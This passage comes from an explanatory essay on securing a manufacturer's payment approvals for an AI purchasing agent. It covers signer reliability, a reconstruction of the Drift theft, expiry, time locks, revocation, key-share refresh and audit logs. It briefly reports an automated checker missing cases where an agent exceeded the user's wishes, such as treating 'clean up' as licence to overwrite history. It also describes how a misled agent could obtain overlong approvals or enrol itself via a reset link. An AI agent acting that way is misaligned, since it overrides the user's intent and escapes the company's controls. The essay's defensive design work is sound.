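Westbrook makes a similar case for ending mandatory double-checking in hospitals. One American children's intensive care unit dropped it for high-risk medicines, followed 4,417 patients over 40 months, and found no increase in errors, length of stay or deaths. Westbrook estimates that second checks take about 300 nursing hours a day in one children's hospital. British researchers also plan to test the idea, and *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (2026) describes their feasibility study.

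One argument for keeping even inattentive signatures is deterrence. A thief or dishonest employee may well try more often once a check is dropped, whereas nurses' errors are accidents and don't become more frequent when a hospital drops one. A poor signer can also stop someone who has to try repeatedly. If a signer has an independent 5% chance of catching each harmful request, a thief who needs ten approvals has a 40% chance of at least one refusal. At 13.6%, the chance is 77%. This helps only if a refusal leads someone to investigate, and it does little against a single large theft.

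A signature also leaves a record and makes someone responsible, which P knows when signing. But the pilots' results give little reason to expect that responsibility alone will make P more careful. If a company gives someone half an hour a day to review 200 requests, the signatures mainly determine whom the company blames for mistakes.

Automated checkers also make mistakes that a person can catch. Anthropic's checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, it counted an instruction to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite the work's history. The person who gave the instruction knows whether it allowed that. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

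For the manufacturer, the evidence favours keeping P and Q for changes of bank details and replacing them with spending caps and a fixed-rule checker for routine payments. If the company also wants a person to sign large payments, it should plant tests among them. If P approves most of the tests, the company can keep the signature as a record, but it should set its caps as though nobody had reviewed the payments.

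## Expiry, delay, revocation and lost keys

Even careful signers sometimes approve a harmful request, and the damage depends on how long the approval stays valid, how soon it takes effect and who can cancel it. Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange on the Solana blockchain, had weak rules on all three. On 1 April 2026, thieves used signatures they had obtained earlier by deception to take control of the exchange, and withdrew about $285 million.

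### The Drift theft

A Security Council of five people controlled Drift's settings. Any two of them could change anything, including who ran the exchange, with immediate effect.

The thieves spent about six months winning the trust of people at Drift. According to The Record's *‘It reads like a spy novel’* (2026), they posed as a trading firm, sent intermediaries to meet Drift's contributors at conferences in several countries, and deposited $1 million of their own money. They may have infected contributors' devices through shared code or a test version of an app.

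BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reconstructs the final weeks from the public ledger:

1. From 11 March, the thieves created a worthless currency, CarbonVote Token, and traded it with themselves until it had a price history near $1.
2. By 23 March, they had apparently got two council members to sign transactions that would help hand over control, probably by misdescribing them. They kept the signatures for later.
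3. On 27 March, Drift replaced a council member and moved to a new council account, which made those signatures useless.
4. By 30 March, the thieves again had the two signatures they needed, this time from the new council.
5. On 1 April, about a minute after Drift made a genuine test withdrawal, they submitted two transactions roughly two seconds apart. One proposed the handover and supplied an approval. The other supplied the second approval and carried out the handover.
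6. They made the exchange accept CarbonVote as collateral, inflated its price and loosened the withdrawal limits. Then they borrowed real assets against it in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes.

An ordinary Solana transaction refers to a recent block, and the network rejects it after 60 to 90 seconds, according to OtterSec's *Solana Multisig Security* (2025). A durable nonce replaces that reference with a value stored in an account, so the transaction stays valid until the value changes. OtterSec warned more than a year before the theft that attackers could collect signatures on these transactions and use them later.

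Drift (2026) later reported that its users lost $295.4 million. It paused the exchange at 18:31 UTC, nearly two and a half hours after the handover. In June, Drift reported that the security firm Mandiant had attributed the theft to a North Korean group.

The change of council members may have removed the best protection, the time lock. The investigators TRM Labs said that moving to a council without one eliminated the "last line of defense" (The Hacker News, 2026). The security vendor Range writes that the move removed an earlier delay, typically of at least 24 hours.

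Several safeguards could have interrupted the theft:

| Step | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|
| Council members signed transactions they misunderstood | Decoding each transaction on a separate device before signing |
| Two signatures were enough | A higher threshold for handing over control |
| The signatures waited for days | Expiry |
| The thieves replaced their lost signatures within three days | Watching the ledger for durable nonce accounts linked to council members, two of which existed by 23 March |
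| The handover took effect at once | A time lock, with an alert to all five members |
| The thieves loosened the limits and emptied the exchange within minutes | A separate time lock on raising limits, and an automatic pause after unusual withdrawals |

Expiry alone might not have stopped the thieves, since people who deceived two councils in a week might also have managed to use each signature within 90 seconds. With a time lock, they would also have needed the other three members to miss the alert. If each of the three independently had a 50% chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one could cancel the handover would have been $1 - 0.5^3$, or 87.5%.

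Drift's plans for reopening cover most of the items in the table. It promised time locks and alerts for critical changes, dedicated signing devices, a check of each transaction outside the signing interface, and no durable nonces for signers.

### Approvals that expire and work once

Each of the manufacturer's approvals already covers one exact action and carries a request number that works only once. Each also needs a deadline, which the payment service should check against its own clock. Because the agent drafts the requests, the service must reject deadlines that are too far in the future. Otherwise a misled agent could ask for an approval that lasts ten years.

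Ninety seconds is too short for most human approvals. Solana gives the example of a finance chief in Tokyo who signs a payment that a controller in New York must also approve. Companies also need time for legal review, or to carry a transaction to an offline machine and back. Durable nonces meet these needs by removing the deadline, though a deadline of a day or two would often be enough. *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Solana's developers have proposed abolishing durable nonces, but not before 5 May 2027 and only once a replacement exists.

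An approval can become wrong before it expires. Suppose P and Q approve changing supplier 118's account from A to B. Before the change takes effect, the supplier discovers a mistake, and finance changes the account to C instead. If the first approval then goes through, the supplier's money goes to B. To prevent this, the service should compare the old account named in the request with the current one and refuse if they differ. Just before it acts, the service should also confirm that the signers are still on its list, the mandate is still in force and the totals are still within their caps.

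A failed attempt should use up the approval. Under the rules in Solana's *Durable nonces*, a transaction that passes the initial checks but then fails still changes the stored value, so nobody can submit it again. If the manufacturer's service left the request number unused after a failure, a thief could keep retrying until conditions suited them.

Deadlines also limit how much the service has to store. In one Ethereum Improvement Proposal, the network keeps a record of a used transaction only until its deadline passes, because the deadline then prevents reuse. Security therefore depends on the clock. If someone sets it back after the service has deleted old request numbers, expired approvals could work again.

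Ganesan adds a counter that rises with every signature from the agent's key. If the last signature the service received was number 812 and a thief uses a copy of the key to sign number 813, the real agent's next signature will also be number 813. The repeated number indicates that two copies of the key may exist, so the service revokes it. The thief's first request still gets through unless something else stops it.

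### Time locks and cancellation

A time lock is an enforced wait between approval and execution, during which someone can cancel the action. The manufacturer could apply one to changes of bank details and to anything that changes the controls:

1. The service collects the required signatures before the request's deadline.
2. It alerts every signer, stating the change and the time it will take effect.
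3. It waits one full working day, counted from when it received the last signature.
4. If nobody cancels, it checks the conditions again and makes the change.
5. If it can't make the change within another day, the approval lapses.

The delay must not start at the time written in a signature, because a thief could then skip it by presenting signatures dated last week. It must also include working hours, because a 24-hour delay that starts on Friday evening ends before anyone in finance returns to work.

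Any one officer or the checker should be able to cancel a pending request, but the agent should be able to cancel only its own. Cancellation takes only one person because a mistaken cancellation delays a supplier's payment, while a missed fraud may lose the money for good. Any change that shortens the delay must itself wait for the full current delay, or a thief would shorten it before requesting a payment.

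A dishonest officer could misuse this power by cancelling everything, including their own removal. The company could stop officers from cancelling their own removal, but then a thief who had deceived P and Q could remove the only officer who objected. Letting a director who isn't a regular signer cancel a removal would help.

### Delay in an emergency

Delay costs money even when nothing is wrong. Suppose a one-day wait adds €5 in extra work and late payments to each of the manufacturer's ten weekly changes, or €50 a week. If the wait gives the company an 87.5% chance of catching a €50,000 fraud that has got past the signers, it saves €43,750 per fraud on average. The delay therefore pays for itself if such a fraud gets past the signers more than once in 875 weeks, or about 17 years.

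It costs far more when the company is trying to stop a theft. If a supplier's payments are going to a thief's account, a one-day wait before the company can change that account may let another payment out. The company needs an emergency route that takes effect immediately but can only stop things:

| One officer can do this at once | This needs the full quorum and the delay |
|---|---|
| Pause payments to one supplier or to everyone | Resume payments |
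| Lower a limit | Raise a limit |
| Revoke a mandate | Issue a mandate |
| Suspend a signer | Add or restore a signer |

A thief with one officer's key could then halt payments, which would be expensive but recoverable. An emergency function that moved all the money to a "safe" account would be much more dangerous, because anyone who could change the destination could steal everything.

Officers must still be able to cancel pending changes during a pause, and each waiting period should start again when the pause ends. Otherwise a thief could start a pause to keep everyone busy while the waiting period on a fraudulent change expired.

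Some genuine changes can't wait. If a supplier's bank closes on the day €18,200 is due, both officers could phone the supplier and approve one payment of that amount to the new account, while the permanent change still goes through the usual delay. This exception needs at least as many signatures as the normal route because a thief will also claim that the change is urgent.

Drift's slow pause shows that a stop has to work within minutes. The withdrawals took about 12 minutes, so most of the money had gone before anyone stopped the exchange. Delays and freezes elsewhere caught about $8.6 million, or 3% of the loss, at the prices in Drift's list of stolen assets. According to Drift, a service that moves assets between blockchains held two of the thieves' transfers until late July, and the issuer of a dollar-backed currency froze three more.

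### Revoking mandates and signers

To revoke a mandate, the manufacturer adds its number to the payment service's revocation list, which the service checks at every request. Any mandates that the agent has passed on to other agents then fail too, because the service verifies the whole chain. If the service used a copy of the list refreshed every ten minutes, a misled agent could keep spending for up to ten minutes after the revocation. A verifier that works offline may never receive the revocation, so mandates for it need to expire very soon after they are issued.

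Ganesan would also revoke an agent's credential automatically when the company's login system ends the session, when the device fails a new attestation, or when the chain of action records breaks.

When an officer leaves or loses a device, the service must reject new signatures from that officer's key and discard its existing signatures on pending requests. Drift's change of council invalidated the signatures collected for the old account, but it didn't remove whatever had let the thieves deceive the signers, and the thieves soon obtained new signatures. A company that finds a fraudulent signature should therefore check how the request reached the signers and inspect their devices before it enrols new keys.

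Some signatures are hard to withdraw. A durable nonce transaction stays valid until someone with authority over the nonce account changes the stored value. A later version of OtterSec's *Solana multisig security* points out that a thief can use their own nonce account. A signer who searches only for accounts in their own name would not find it.

### Replacing old key shares

Revocation is harder with a threshold signature, because the bank sees only one public key and doesn't know who holds the shares. In the earlier example, the agent, P and Q held the shares 10, 13 and 16, which were points on the line $7 + 3x$ modulo 17. The private key was 7, and any two shares were enough to sign.

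Suppose Q leaves and a new officer, R, takes over position 3. The remaining holders refresh the shares by adding a random line that passes through zero. If the agent picks $2x$ and P picks $3x$, they add $5x$ in total:

$$7 + 3x + 5x = 7 + 8x.$$

Each sends the other the point it needs, and together they can compute R's share without either of them learning it.

| Holder | Old share | New share |
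|---|---|---|
| Agent | 10 | 15 |
| P | 13 | 6 |
| Position 3 | 16, held by Q | 14, held by R |

The key is still 7, so the bank notices no change. The agent and R can recover it with the weights 10 and 8, since $10 \cdot 15 + 8 \cdot 14 = 262$, which is 7 modulo 17. Combining Q's old share with the agent's new one gives $10 \cdot 15 + 8 \cdot 16 = 278$, which is 6 modulo 17, the wrong key.

But Q's old share still works with any other old share. If P's phone has a backup that contains 13, a thief who gets that backup and Q's old share can recover the key. So the agent and P must destroy their old shares, including every backup. If the company can't be sure that they have, it should create a new key and ask the bank to stop accepting the old one.

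Regular refreshing also prevents a thief from combining a share stolen in March with another stolen in June, provided the holders refreshed their shares in between. It does little against a thief who takes enough shares at once, as happened at Chainflip, a cryptocurrency exchange service, on 21 November 2026. Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* reports that the thief registered a new computer with the network and used a flaw in its networking software to copy key shares from other members' machines. About a day after registering, the thief signed withdrawals worth $12.6 million without involving the network.

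A thief with enough shares also bypasses any delay that the signers' own software enforces. A delay or limit still applies only if the verifier enforces it. If the manufacturer splits its bank key, it should also ask the bank for a daily limit.

### The risk of being locked out

Every signature that a quorum requires is also a key that somebody can lose. Suppose each of three signers has a 2% chance of losing a key in a year, the losses are independent and nobody replaces a lost key. A 3-of-3 quorum fails if anyone loses a key:

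$$1 - 0.98^3 = 5.9\%.$$

A 2-of-3 quorum fails only if at least two people do:

$$3 \cdot 0.02^2 \cdot 0.98 + 0.02^3 = 0.12\%.$$

The table adds the risk of theft, assuming that each key has an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year.

| Quorum | Company locked out | Thief has enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.0008% | 3.0% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | 5.9% | 0.0001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.001% |

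Requiring three of five keys protects better against both loss and theft than requiring two of three. The signers can lose two keys instead of one and still approve actions, and a thief needs three keys instead of two. However, it requires two more devices and training two more people.

Replacing lost keys promptly matters as much as the quorum. If the company replaces every lost key within a week, a 2-of-3 quorum fails only when a second key is lost within a week of the first. The chance of that is about $0.06 \cdot 2 \cdot 0.02 / 52$, or 0.005% a year. But someone has to notice a loss before the key can be replaced, so officers who rarely sign should test their devices every month. One event can also destroy several keys. A 0.5% yearly chance of a fire that destroys all three keys would raise the 2-of-3 risk from 0.12% to about 0.6%, so the officers shouldn't keep their devices in the same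 room.

The rule for replacing a key must not require a signature from that key. The company could let two officers and a director approve a replacement for the agent's or the checker's key, after the usual delay.

### Recovery as a way in

A thief doesn't need to steal keys if it is easier to persuade the company to issue new ones. Imagine a help desk that enrols a new phone for any caller who knows an officer's birthday and staff number. If a thief's call succeeds 5% of the time for each of three officers, independently, the chance of getting at least two keys is

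$$3 \cdot 0.05^2 \cdot 0.95 + 0.05^3 = 0.7\%.$$

That is about 24 times the theft risk shown in the table. Sending a reset link to the finance inbox would be worse, because the purchasing agent reads that inbox and could use the link to enrol itself as an officer.

A safer procedure makes recovery slow and visible. If R reports a lost phone:

1. Any officer suspends R's key. It can no longer approve anything, but it can still cancel.
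2. Someone who isn't a signer checks R's identity in person, and R enrols a new device there.
3. P, Q and a director approve the new key.
4. The service alerts R at every contact address it held before the report, and waits three working days.

If a thief impersonated R, the real R would get the alert and could cancel the replacement, because the suspended key can still do that. But a thief who had stolen R's phone could also use it to block the replacement. In that case, the director should confirm the theft with R face to face and remove the old key completely.

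Some companies also keep a spare key in a safe. Nobody uses it day to day, so people may not notice if it goes missing. The manufacturer should seal it, check the seal regularly and have the service alert everyone whenever someone uses the key. The spare should count as only one of the signatures needed for a quorum.

### The record to keep

After a loss, investigators have to work out who approved what. For each request, including those that officers refused, cancelled or let expire, the payment service should record four things:

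| Record | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| The full request and its hash | The exact action under review | Why the agent asked for it |
| The screen as the service sent it | Which facts the officer's device was supposed to display | Whether the officer read them |
| The signatures and when they arrived | Which keys approved that action | Who was holding the device |
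| The outcome, with the bank's reply | What the company did and when | Whether the money reached the right person |

To make tampering visible, the service can link the records in a hash chain, in which each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

$$h_n = H(\text{record}_n, h_{n-1}).$$

If someone alters a record, its hash changes, and so does every later one. An intruder who controls the service could recompute them all, so an outsider needs a copy of the hashes. In Ganesan's design, every signed request carries the latest hash to the service that receives it, and the program that keeps the records also registers hashes with a public log from time to time. An administrator can still stop the recording, but the program sends a signed signal at regular intervals, so a gap in the signals would show when it was switched off.

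Outside copies also help to settle disputes about stolen keys. If P reports a stolen phone on Wednesday and denies approving a change on Monday, the signature alone can't show when it was made. But if the company's auditor received a hash covering that signature on Monday evening, the signature existed by then, so either P approved the change or the thief had access earlier than P thought.

The Drift case shows why the record should include what signers see on their screens. Within two days of the theft, BlockSec could use the public ledger to trace the accounts, approvals and withdrawals. But the ledger doesn't show what the two council members saw when they signed, so BlockSec could only infer that someone had misled them. The supposed trading firm had also deleted its chat with Drift.
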